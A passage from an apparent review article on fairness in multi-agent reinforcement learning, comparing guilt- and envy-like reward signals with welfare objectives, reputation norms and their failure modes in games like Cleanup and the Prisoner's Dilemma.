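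### Who does the cleaning

The benevolent agents with true rewards had the highest collective return in the Cleanup table, but their poorest member earned nothing. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Benevolence allows this because a cleaner can meet its objective when the others eat apples, even if it eats none itself.

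Using reward estimates in the policy update helped the poorest agent, but the two lowest earners still did 89% of the cleaning. Self-referenced inequity aversion was the only combination in which the agents shared the work. The two lowest earners in that group did 51% of the cleaning, not far above the 40% of an equal split. Nash welfare was 270, about the same as the average return. The group's collective return was about 12% lower than that of the benevolent agents with true rewards.

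Estimating others' rewards does not by itself make agents fair. When benevolent agents added their estimates to the reward, without the look-ahead, they produced 1,512 and left the poorest agent with nothing, almost the same result as with true rewards. The poorest agent's outcome depended more on which preference the agents had and where it entered learning than on whether the rewards were true or estimated.

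### Taking turns at the lever

In Escape Room, three of five agents have to pull the lever while the other two leave. Under every successful method, the same two agents earned 10 in every episode and the same three lost 1.

To encourage the agents to take turns, Mohamed and colleagues gave each one a standing ledger, a running average of what it and the others have earned per episode, with estimates for the others. An agent that has been ahead gets less credit for its gains:

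adjusted reward = reward − κ × (how far ahead it has been) × (any positive reward)

The middle term is a fraction between 0 and 1, and κ sets the strength. The ledger takes effect only once some agent is earning well. When it was active from the start, it penalised the first agent to earn anything, and cooperation never formed.

Five inequity-averse agents shared the lever in all eight runs with the ledger, but never without it. The lowest return rose from −1 to 1.27 per episode, but the collective return fell from 17 to about 13.

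This loss arises because the agents do not coordinate whose turn it is. They pull the lever as often as one would expect if each decided independently. With five agents, each pulls at the first step with a probability of 0.35, so exactly three pull with a probability of

10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18

which is also the share that Mohamed and colleagues observed. Even at the best possible probability, 0.6, independent agents would get it right at the first step only 35% of the time. Better records did not help either. Agents lost about as much when they could observe their own standing, or when they shared one ledger of true returns. They would need some way to agree on who pays this time, such as a signal or a fixed order.

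Mohamed and colleagues tried 24 settings in Cleanup and found no clear benefit from the ledger for benevolent agents. They explain that cleaning is continuous work, so agents cannot easily take turns at it.

### Narrow views and different tastes

When Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent's view from the whole map to a 15 by 15 window, benevolent agents with estimates in the policy update still cooperated. Their collective return in Cleanup was about 1,280 without memory and 1,725 with it. In Harvest, their return without memory was 646, compared with 187 for plain PPO. These agents trained for longer than those with the full view, so their returns are not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

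Self-referenced inequity aversion was the fairest method with the full view, but it failed without it. Agents without memory earned nothing in Cleanup, even though their reward estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The look-ahead was the problem, because the critic had to value a position using a window that showed a part of the map it had never learned to judge from that position. Guilty agents then reacted to leads that did not exist. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also reduced their return from 573 to nothing. Removing it from the self-referenced agents raised their return to only 111, so the look-ahead may not be the whole explanation.

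The narrow window also exposes a limit of the method. Mohamed and colleagues write that their agents use only information they could have obtained by watching. That is fair with the full view, because every agent observes the whole map. With the narrow view, each agent still receives the other agents' observations during training, including views of places it cannot see itself. Similarly, makers of self-driving cars might keep their cars' objectives private but share the camera footage. After training, each agent needs only its own observations.

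A further experiment dropped the assumption that all agents value the same things equally. In Cleanup, two of the five agents earned 2 per apple instead of 1, so each agent misjudged the rewards of agents that earned the other amount. The poorest agent still earned more in self-referenced groups than in groups that used true rewards. Its return was 101 versus 1 with benevolence, and 224 versus 117 with inequity aversion.

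This error was mild. An apple was good for every agent, so one that misjudged its value by a factor of two still knew what would help. None of the agents, even those that saw the true rewards, considered the difference when dividing the apples, so the experiment could not show what agents lose by missing it. A harder test would include agents that are rewarded for different things, or an agent that is penalized for something that rewards another. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's model of its own reward does not work for agents whose rewards come from different events.

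### Showing hunger

An agent needs much less information if others display how they are doing. In a 2014 study of social displays, Sequeira and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents that each chose at every step whether to eat. Only a limited share of the population could eat at once, and if too many tried, they became hungrier. Each agent was full, almost hungry or hungry. When two agents met, each could see whether the other looked hungry or full, and received a social reward of −1 if the other was hungry at the next step and +1 otherwise.

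When there was food for half the population, average fitness, the fittest agent's fitness and inequality all rose as agents gave more weight to the social reward and met more often. With less food, the displays no longer helped the average agent, but the fittest agent gained even more. Sequeira and colleagues describe the fittest agents as "high-status" agents that benefit because others learn to appreciate their healthy displays.

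The learning rule suggests a simpler explanation. One agent among 100 can do little about whether the agent it meets is hungry, so its social reward depends mostly on luck and on how the group is doing. The rule makes the agent's latest action more probable in proportion to the reward, without first subtracting an expected reward as an actor-critic does. Healthy companions therefore reinforce whatever habit an agent already has, and hungry ones weaken it. Over time, some agents would come to eat often and others rarely. This would keep the number of eaters close to what the food supply allows, which raises the average, but the agents that rarely eat would do badly. Sequeira and colleagues did find a wide spread of eating habits in the fittest populations.

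The displays are slightly misleading by design, because an almost hungry agent looks full. Its companion earns the full social reward even though the agent will be hungry after one more missed meal. The agents cannot fake their displays, so the experiment does not show whether they could gain by pretending to be hungry.

### Prices and total demand

In some environments, agents can see information about the group but not about any individual. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies software agents that schedule household appliances when electricity costs more at times of high demand. In its simplified game, two households prefer the same time. If both use it, each pays a congestion cost of 1. If one moves, it pays 1 + p for the inconvenience and the other pays nothing. If both move to the same other time, each pays 2 + p. With p between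 0 and 1, neither household gains by moving alone, although the total cost would be lower if one did.

The households do best by taking turns. To encourage this, the agents receive a bonus when three conditions hold:

- The agent has given up some benefit, meaning that its schedule costs it more than its best reply to the others' total demand would.
- Its own cost is below its average.
- The population's cost is below its average.

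An agent can check all of these from its own schedule, the total demand and the price. The bonus is a social signal that does not depend on any agent's private reward, though it is not modelled on an emotion.

With p = 0.5, the bonus cut costs by about 25%. This is as much as perfect turn-taking can save, since taking turns lowers the average cost from 1 to (0 + 1.5)/2 = 0.75. The bonus also led simulated populations to take turns even when they gave little weight to the future. Without it, such populations mostly kept to their preferred time.

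Perera and colleagues also looked at households with the bonus facing households without it. Both did better than if neither had it, and the researchers conclude that adopting the bonus does not put a household at a disadvantage. But households with the bonus are more likely to move from their preferred time first, so their benefit comes later. With a discount factor of 0.51, the paper's formulas give an average cost of 0.99 for the household that moves first and 0.51 for the other, compared with 1 if both keep to their preferred time. At a discount factor of 0.95, the costs are much closer, at 0.77 and 0.73.

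The agent's inference can also be wrong. It treats low costs as a sign of mutual cooperation, but costs might fall because windy weather made power cheap. The agent could then receive a bonus for a sacrifice that nobody returned. This risk hardly arises with two households under fixed prices, because an agent can subtract its own use from the total to find exactly how much the other used. In a city it would know much less. Perera and colleagues say that identifying mutual cooperation needs more work and suggest statistical analysis of demand and prices.

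### Inferring how altruistic someone is

Behaviour is often visible when rewards are not, but the same behaviour can have different motives. A cook who keeps standing in front of the pot may enjoy cooking or may want to stop a colleague from using it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. They assume that agent i in a group of n pursues

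Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ/(n − 1)) Σₖ rₖ

where rᵢ is its own reward, the sum covers the other agents' rewards, and λᵢ is its altruism. An altruistic agent has a positive λᵢ, a selfish one has 0 and a spiteful one has a negative value.

Villin and Dimitrakakis observe each agent in more than one group. If the cook still stands at the pot when paired with a colleague who never cooks, he probably wants to use it himself. They prove that observing every agent in two sufficiently different groups is enough, in principle, to determine its altruism exactly and its own rewards up to a constant. In randomly generated three-player games, their best method had an altruism error of 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with only one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

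Another experiment tested an AI partner that acts on these inferences. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen. They differed in whether they wanted to cook, deliver dishes or both, and all were selfish or slightly spiteful. The AI replaced one chef and could take on any level of altruism towards the other. When it had learned from all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards, although none of the chefs had shown altruism.

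An existing method that had learned from one pair did much worse. As its intended altruism rose, its partner's outcome did not improve and sometimes declined. The AI was probably working towards what it wrongly believed the chef wanted, and more altruism made it pursue that wrong goal harder. A mistaken estimate of what a partner wants can therefore do more harm in a very altruistic agent than in a selfish one, which would ignore it.

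Villin and Dimitrakakis still assume that the agents they observe already know one another's rewards, as longtime colleagues might know each other's goals. Their method lets an outside observer learn from such a group, but it doesn't explain how agents new to each other would learn each other's rewards.

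## Do these agents share more fairly, and is an emotion-like signal needed for that?

Research on cooperation reports gains of three kinds: the group earns more, the shares become more equal, or the worst-off agent earns more. One of these gains does not guarantee the others. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) calls fairness "often orthogonal" to cooperation and efficiency, and a small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose three agents earn 2, 6 and 10, and then their behaviour changes.

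| What changes | Returns | Total | Equality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2, 6, 10 | 18 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Only the total rises | 1, 7, 16 | 24 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Only equality rises | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Only the lowest return rises | 3, 3, 12 | 18 | 0.67 | 3 |

In some of the experiments described so far, high group earnings and equal sharing also occurred one without the other. Benevolent agents in Cleanup earned the most as a group while their poorest member got nothing, and emotion in Colored Trails made scores more equal without raising the average. In Cleanup groups of five, guilt raised both the total and the lowest return, which is better evidence of fair sharing than either figure alone.

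### Levelling down

If three agents' returns change from 2, 6 and 10 to 2, 2 and 2, the returns become equal, but two agents lose and none gains. Philosophers use such cases to argue against the view that equality is good in itself, and call this the levelling-down objection. It applies to agents that are penalized for unequal returns, because they can reduce inequality by destroying what others have.

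With Fehr and Schmidt's formula and an envy weight of 1, the agent that earns 2 has a utility of 2 − ½(4 + 8) = −4. Destroying the others' surplus would raise its utility to 2. It would even prefer that all three earn nothing, which would give it a utility of 0. Hughes and colleagues' envious agents did much the same with the button that destroyed a neighbour's apples, and the fines in Harvest can have this effect too.

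One reply is that guilt, unlike envy, can lead an agent to give. Suppose the richest of n agents hands 1 unit to a poorer agent who remains poorer afterwards. Its lead over that agent shrinks by 2 and its lead over each of the other n − 2 agents shrinks by 1, so the gaps shrink by n in total. Since the formula divides guilt by n − 1, giving is worthwhile if

β > (n − 1)/n

As in the two-player case, throwing the unit away is worthwhile only if the guilt weight β is above 1, so an agent with β between the two thresholds will give the unit away but not destroy it.

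That range is narrow in large groups. It starts at 0.5 with two agents, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. It widens when a sacrifice gives others more than the agent loses, as cleaning the river can. If an agent gives up 1 unit and the recipient gains 4, the range for a group of five starts at 0.5 instead of 0.8.

The reply also depends on the agent having some way to give to others. An agent without one can reduce its guilt only by earning less. In Mohamed and colleagues' tuning runs in Cleanup, the agents with strong guilt harvested nothing. Guilt is therefore safer than envy, but it can still make outcomes more equal by lowering the agent's own earnings rather than raising those of others.

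### Objectives that favour the worst off

A designer can also leave out emotion-like signals and train agents directly on a measure of how good a distribution is. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) distinguishes two common approaches. One combines everyone's returns in a single welfare function, and the other measures inequality separately and combines it with the total return.

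Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take the first approach and require a fair welfare function to have three properties:

- Efficiency: the score rises if someone gains and nobody loses.
- Impartiality: it makes no difference which individual gets which return.
- Equity: the score rises if a better-off individual gives something to a worse-off one, as long as the gift is smaller than the gap between them.

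Requiring efficiency rules out levelling down, which means making agents equal by reducing what the better-off get without helping anyone else. Zimmer and colleagues point out that without this requirement, giving nothing to everyone would be as good as giving 100 to everyone.

A common choice is the generalised Gini welfare function. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights:

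G = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Suppose there are three agents and each weight is half the one before, so the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Returns of 2, 6 and 10 then score 4.3, and lowering them all to 2 reduces the score to 2. However, returns of 1, 7 and 16 score 4.9, so an agent that maximises G may still make the poorest agent poorer if the others gain enough. Putting all the weight on the lowest return would prevent this, but returns of 2, 2 and 2 would then score the same as 2, 6 and 10.

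Another family, α-fairness, applies a function to each agent's return and adds up the results. The function flattens as the return grows, so a gain counts for more if it goes to an agent with a low return. (This α is unrelated to envy.) At α = 1 the function is the logarithm, and the sum ranks outcomes in the same order as plain Nash welfare. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so Zimmer and colleagues could not apply α-fairness directly to tasks with negative rewards. The fines in Cleanup and Harvest would cause the same problem.

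Both families are still used. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) discusses both, and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalised Gini function.

### One controller and many users

In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) trained a single controller to serve several users. It receives a separate reward for each user and maximises the generalised Gini welfare of the users' expected returns. The researchers adapted three standard learning algorithms to this objective and tested them on three tasks: protecting both sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling the traffic lights at a crossing of four roads, and dividing bandwidth among 16 computers.

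In all three tasks, the adapted algorithms scored higher on the welfare function than the originals and produced less inequality. In the conservation task, the rarer species also had a higher density. The originals achieved a higher average, since that is what they maximise, but Siddique and colleagues found that the loss from training for fairness was limited.

They also showed that a fair policy may need to act at random. If only one of two users can receive 10 in an episode, a controller that always picks the same user leaves the other with nothing, whereas one that tosses a coin gives each an expected return of 5. With a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off user and 1/3 on the other, the welfare of these expected returns is 5 with the coin toss, compared with 3.3 if the same user always wins.

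If the designer instead computes welfare after each episode and averages the results, both controllers score 3.3. This is why *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for maximising the welfare of expected returns rather than expected welfare. The better choice probably depends on whether users take part often enough for the coin tosses to even out. Expected welfare can also be hard to maximise. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) proved in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that finding even an approximately optimal policy for expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable, though their adapted form of Q-learning did better in experiments than weighted-sum methods.

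A central controller has no private interests, so it has no temptation to defect in these tasks. The results show that agents can learn fairness as an objective, which is easier than getting self-interested agents to adopt fairness.

### Rewarding an agent for staying near the average

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent its own fairness objective. In their fair-efficient network (FEN), an agent tracks u, its average reward per step so far, and compares it with the group's average, ū. Its fair-efficient reward is

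(ū/c) / (ε + |u/ū − 1|)

where c is the most an agent can earn in one step and ε, which they set to 0.1, prevents division by zero. The numerator rises with the group's earnings, and the denominator grows as the agent moves away from the average in either direction.

The formula is not modelled on an emotion, but it penalises the same two gaps as envy and guilt, and does so heavily. If four agents share a resource perfectly, ū is 0.25 and each receives 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. An agent 10% above or below that average receives 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, the same as if all four shared equally but earned half as much.

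Jiang and Lu found that a single policy had trouble learning from this reward, so they split each agent into a controller and four sub-policies. The controller receives the fair-efficient reward and regularly chooses which sub-policy acts. One sub-policy learns only to earn extrinsic reward. The others learn behaviour that is varied and easy for the controller to tell apart. After training, the controller usually chose the earning sub-policy when the agent had earned less than the group's average, and another when it had earned more. In one task, the other sub-policies had learned to stay away from the resources.

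The effect is clearest in two of their tests. In job scheduling, four agents on a small grid compete for one square, which earns its occupant a reward of 1 per step. In the other, ten Pac-Man characters hunt ghosts and become larger and faster with each one they eat, so an early lead tends to grow. The inequality columns again give the coefficient of variation.

| Agents | Jobs: time the square is in use | Jobs: inequality | Jobs: lowest reward per step | Ghosts: total eaten | Ghosts: inequality | Ghosts: fewest eaten by one agent |
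|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 791 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Inequity-averse | 72% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 702 | 0.80 | 2 |
| FEN, single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 251 | 0.06 | 23 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 830 | 0.06 | 79 |

FEN agents did better than self-interested agents in every respect except the use of the square. The single-policy version of FEN shows that agents can share equally and still get little. Its ghost hunters shared as equally as those using full FEN, but ate less than a third as many ghosts. The poorest of them still ate far more than the poorest self-interested hunters, so the equality did not come only from making better-off agents worse off. In a third test, where five agents each made one part of a product, the single-policy agents were more equal than the self-interested ones but finished 15 products to their 19, while FEN agents finished 48.

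The table also directly compares FEN with an emotion-like signal, envy and guilt. Agents with this signal shared somewhat more fairly than self-interested agents, but much less fairly than FEN agents. Jiang and Lu conclude that modelling envy and guilt is not effective in fairness problems.

That conclusion is too broad, because the test put inequity aversion at a disadvantage. Jiang and Lu used the weights from Cleanup and Harvest, α = 5 and β = 0.05, but the formula they give compares rewards from a single step instead of running totals. In job scheduling, the agent on the square would then receive 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, while each waiting agent would receive −5/3, or about −1.67. An agent that handed over the square would therefore lose about 2.6 in reward per step, compared with 1 for a selfish agent. Yet the inequity-averse agents shared more than the selfish ones, so this incentive does not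 fully explain their behaviour. Still, a fairer test would use running totals and tune the weights, which Jiang and Lu acknowledge may greatly affect the results.

### Learning to earn before learning to share

When Zimmer and colleagues tested FEN on nine connected traffic lights, its performance collapsed once the controllers began choosing among the sub-policies. They suggest that several agents chose badly at the same time, which lowered the group's average, and that the others then chose worse behaviour to stay close to that average, which lowered it further. FEN's waiting times were less unequal than those of lights that changed at random, but its total waiting time was the longest of all the methods.

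Their own method gives each agent two policies. The self-oriented policy learns to earn reward for the agent, and the team-oriented policy learns to maximise welfare, taking the first policy's suggestion as one of its inputs. Agents start with the self-oriented policy and phase it out by the middle of training. To train the team-oriented policies, agents share how much better or worse things went than their critics predicted. Each agent weights its policy update by the sum of these numbers. With the generalised Gini function, the worst-off agent's number counts most in the sum. The update is similar to the one used by Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents, which give all other agents equal weight.

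In the ghost-hunting task, this method with the generalised Gini function was more productive and fairer than FEN. In another version, only two of the ten agents could collect one of the three resources. Those two collected no more than the others under FEN, but under α-fairness they collected a good deal of the restricted resource, which increased inequality without taking anything from the other agents.

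The method depends heavily on how widely agents share information during training. The table gives Zimmer and colleagues' results for job scheduling, with welfare agents that use the generalised Gini function.

| Agents | Time the square is in use | Inequality | Lowest reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 100% | 1.64 | 0.00 |
| Welfare, learning signals from all agents | 91% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
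| Welfare, learning signals from neighbours only | 87% | 1.07 | 0.02 |
| FEN, knowing the group's average | 93% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| FEN, estimating the average | 72% | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Most of the fairness disappeared when agents could learn only from their neighbours. FEN also performed worse when agents had to estimate the average by repeatedly exchanging estimates, although Jiang and Lu had found that this made almost no difference in the ghost-hunting task.

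Later methods have beaten both in some tasks, but none has clearly replaced them. *DECAF* (2025) learns utility and fairness separately. This helps when designers add small rewards to speed up learning, such as a reward for moving towards a job, because a method that computes fairness from rewards also counts these extras. In *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a method for agents that move to different goals outperformed FEN in groups of three to ten. But *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025) reports that when fairness was weighted heavily, FEN succeeded in 43% of cases and the newer method in 11%. FEN also divided the work more evenly.

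### Fair offers from plain learners

In all these methods, a designer tells the agents to be fair, but in the ultimatum game fairness can also emerge among agents that maximise only their own payoff. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two Q-learners took turns as proposer and responder. The proposer could offer a low share, half or a high share, and the responder could set its minimum acceptable share at one of the same three levels. Each agent could see what both had done in the previous round.

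Fair offers became common when the agents had a small learning rate, which preserved past experience, and a large discount factor, which made them value future rewards. Strategies that led to failed deals disappeared first, and the agents then settled on either half or the low share. Responders could reach the fair outcome by refusing low offers, which cost them money at first but taught proposers to offer more.

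The discount factor γ limits how many rounds a responder can refuse an unfair offer and still gain from it. Suppose a responder can accept 20 out of 100 in every round, or refuse for k rounds and receive 50 from then on. Refusing is better if 50γ^k > 20, or γ^k > 0.4, which allows at most one refusal when γ = 0.5 and eight when γ = 0.9.

The result also held when the agents had fixed or random roles and when a whole population played along a line. In another study, agents on a two-dimensional grid raised or lowered their offers and minimums step by step, and the same learning settings favoured fairness. In the first study, however, half was one of only three options, so the agents did not have to find an even split among many possible splits.

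Plain learners sometimes cooperate without sharing fairly. Zheng and colleagues report that the same two settings favour cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but that one player earned noticeably more than the other near the border between cooperation and defection. They also describe learners who decided each evening whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. The group reached the best possible attendance because most agents formed fixed habits while one "pathetic individual" kept switching, which helped the others but left it worse off.

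### Fairness through reputation

Q-learners in the ultimatum game can teach a partner to be fair because they play with the same partner again. In a larger population, reputation can have a similar effect. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) simulated 50 Q-learners in a game where a donor can give up 1 unit of reward to give another agent 10. Each agent had a good or bad reputation and belonged to either a majority of 45 or a minority of 5. Donors could take both reputation and group into account.

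After each game, a fixed rule called a social norm updated the donor's reputation. Under the stern judging norm, it is good to help a good agent or refuse a bad one, and bad to refuse a good agent or help a bad one. Under image scoring, helping is always good and refusing is always bad. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group, so fairness is 0.5 when one group earns half as much on average as the other. They ran each simulation for 250,000 interactions and repeated it 50 times.

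With stern judging, the agents learned to be both cooperative and fair. When stern judging was used within groups and image scoring between groups, some populations still did well, but often only the majority benefited from cooperation. One reason may be that image scoring gives an agent a bad reputation for refusing to help a bad member of the other group, even when the refusal is a justified punishment.

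This measure compares only the averages of the two groups, so it would miss inequality within either one. The agents also need a shared system that observes and judges every donation with few errors. Smit and Santos set each error rate at 1%. They note that reputation would be harder to use in sequential games, where it is often unclear which action deserves punishment.

### What envy and guilt can add

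Agents can therefore share fairly without any emotion-like signal. Guilt and envy may still have practical advantages, such as timing. *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025) assigns workers to tasks and scores fairness only when the schedule is complete, because even the last assignment can make it unfair. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* notes that the welfare of expected returns cannot be divided into per-step rewards. Guilt, by contrast, provides an early warning, and in Cleanup it helped only when it was prompt. This advantage is smaller over methods like that of Zimmer and colleagues, which weight each step's learning signal by how well off the agents currently are.

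Another advantage of guilt and envy is that agents don't need to agree on a common objective. Each agent can learn from its own modified reward, and a designer can give the signal to just one agent, as with the lone envious agent in Harvest. Training on a welfare function usually requires control over the whole group. But FEN agents also learn separately, and each needs only the group's average, whereas an inequity-averse agent needs everyone's running total or an estimate of it.

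Envy can also lead an agent to reject an unfair offer in a single encounter. Plain Q-learners refuse such an offer only if they expect better ones later, and reputation works only if others learn what an agent did.

The main disadvantage of envy and guilt is that they depend on the gaps between agents' rewards, so an outcome can score higher because someone has lost. This never happens with a welfare function that has positive weights. The weights on envy and guilt also need tuning for each game, though welfare functions have weights to choose too.

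It is much less clear how the approaches compare in social dilemmas. Jiang and Lu compared them on tasks that have neither the river of Cleanup nor the fines of Harvest. Neither Siddique and colleagues nor Zimmer and colleagues tested their methods against envy or guilt, and Smit and Santos compared social norms only with one another. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) apply fairness objectives to games where agents' interests conflict. A useful comparison in such games would give agents with emotion-like signals and agents with fairness objectives the same information about others, and report the total return, equality and the lowest return separately.

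## What new failures do the signals create?

An emotion-like signal gives an agent something new to pursue, which creates new ways to fail. Selfish partners can exploit the agent's concern for them, and weights that suit one setting may work badly in another. Both problems appear in several experiments. The agent may also find a way to reduce the signal without helping anyone, as happened in one experiment. Selfish partners can also learn to trigger the signal on purpose by faking distress, though this risk is supported only by argument so far.

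### Cooperating with a partner that always defects

An agent in the fast-and-slow model described earlier kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem systematically. They paired Q-learners for 10,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 1 when one player exploits the other. Selfish agents learned from their own payoffs. The others learned only from a reward based on a moral theory:

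- Utilitarian: the two players' total payoff
- Deontological: −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0
- Kindness: 5 for cooperating with anyone
- Equality: 1 minus the gap between the two payoffs divided by their total
- Mixed: half equality and half kindness, with the reward for kindness scaled down to 1

The deontological penalty is close to everyday guilt because an agent receives it for harming a cooperative partner rather than for having more. The table shows each agent's reward against a partner that always defects, calculated from these definitions, and the result of 100 runs against a selfish learner.

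| Agent | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting | Result against a selfish learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5 | 4 | Exploited in every run |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | Exploited in every run |
| Kindness | 5 | 0 | Exploited in every run |
| Mixed | 0.7 | 0.5 | Exploited in every run |
| Equality | 0.4 | 1 | Mutual defection in every run |

Most of these agents cooperated because their rewards favored cooperation. A utilitarian agent cooperates even with a defector because this raises the pair's total to 5 a round, compared with the 4 that two selfish agents would earn. The defector's payoff rises from 2 to 4, while the victim's falls from 2 to 1.

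The deontological agent, by contrast, earns 0 against a defector whatever it does. Since all its learned values start at zero, the values of both actions against a defector stay there. Its choice must therefore depend on how the program breaks ties, and a different rule might have produced an agent that defects against defectors. For this reason, the fact that defectors exploit it in these pairs is weak evidence about guilt.

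Only the equality agent protected itself, but it was a less reliable partner. Mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, and pairs of equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs. Equality agents also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, though this faded with longer training.

Tennant and colleagues found less exploitation in two milder games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, selfish agents exploited agents that always cooperated in 56–57% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, they did so in at most 43% of runs. These figures probably reflect unfinished learning as well as the games themselves. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish agent earns 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating in the Volunteer's Dilemma, but 4 by defecting and 5 by cooperating in the Stag Hunt. A fully trained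 selfish agent would therefore always exploit such a partner in the Volunteer's Dilemma and never do so in the Stag Hunt.

### Mixed populations

In a larger group, cooperative agents might be able to avoid exploiters. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested populations of 16 in which each agent chose a partner in every episode after seeing everyone's last move. The populations included the selfish type, four of the moral types above (without the mixed one), and four antisocial opposites, such as an "aggressive" agent rewarded for defecting. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the others. An agent that exploited a cooperator now received 4 and the cooperator received nothing, while two defectors received 1 each.

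In populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, about 70% of agents were cooperating by the end. With a deontological majority, only about 60% were, even though the deontological agents cooperated almost all the time. They also earned the least of any type overall. Aggressive agents and "anti-utilitarian" agents, which try to minimise the total payoff, earned especially large payoffs alongside them.

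Selfish agents mostly defected in every population. They cooperated most often, nearly 40% of the time, when equality agents were the majority. Among utilitarians, their cooperation fell to about 10%. This fits the results for pairs, since an equality agent defects against a defector while a utilitarian keeps cooperating. But the population with an equality majority reached equality through mutual defection as often as through mutual cooperation.

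These populations are a harsh test, since few designers would build an agent that is rewarded when everyone does badly. The moral agents were also unusually easy to exploit because, apart from the utilitarians, none was rewarded for its own payoff. An inequity-averse agent, by contrast, keeps its extrinsic reward. Tennant and colleagues suggest studying rewards that mix selfish and moral aims.

### When guilt can survive

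Evolutionary models of guilt have the same problem. Agents in these models copy the strategies of more successful agents instead of learning from reward. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) extends a 2017 model by Pereira and colleagues in which agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. A guilty agent defects in the first round, gives up γ of its payoff to relieve its guilt, and then cooperates. Some agents never become guilty, and others give up γ after each defection but keep defecting.

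Suppose b is 3, c is 1, γ is 2 and the game lasts ten rounds. The definitions then give these payoffs, excluding any cost of finding out whether a partner is guilty.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Guilty | 16 | 16 |
| Guilty | Defector without guilt | −11 | 27 |
| Guilty only if the partner is too | Defector without guilt | 0 | 0 |
| Guilty | Guilty, but keeps defecting | −11 | 7 |

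A defector without guilt earns 27 from a guilty partner, more than the 16 that guilty agents earn from each other. Such defectors therefore spread in a population where everyone meets everyone. Cimpeanu and colleagues restate the 2017 study's condition that guilt benefits an agent only if its partner is not trying to harm it, or is harming it but also becomes guilty. They call guilt under this condition social guilt. A socially guilty agent keeps defecting when it meets a defector without guilt, so it loses only the payoff deducted for observing its partner.

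The penalty for relieving guilt, γ, must also be greater than c for a guilty pair to do better than an agent that keeps defecting and taking the penalty. That agent earns 9b − 10γ from a guilty partner, while each member of a guilty pair earns 9(b − c) − γ. If γ were 0.5 in the example, the persistent defector would earn 22 and each member of the guilty pair 17.5, so defectors would gain by becoming guilty and continuing to defect.

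Cimpeanu and colleagues also found that guilt survives over a wider range of costs when agents interact only with their neighbours in a network. Guilty agents can then form clusters, which protect even those that do not check whether a partner is guilty. This is similar to the assortative matchmaking that let cleaners prosper in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but here the grouping results from the network's structure.

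### Relief that helps nobody

Tennant and colleagues' deontological agents also show a different failure. They could choose cooperative partners but mostly chose aggressive and anti-utilitarian ones, which then exploited them. Tennant and colleagues explain that the agents are penalized only for defecting against a cooperator, so an agent that always picks a defector cannot easily incur the penalty.

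Agents that had learned to cooperate still explored by choosing at random in 5% of games, so they defected by accident about 2.5% of the time. With a penalty of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, each game with a cooperator carried an expected penalty of 0.125. Games with defectors carried none, and being exploited didn't reduce an agent's reward, because the reward ignored its own payoff. The agents therefore learned to avoid partners they could wrong, which allowed defectors to prosper.

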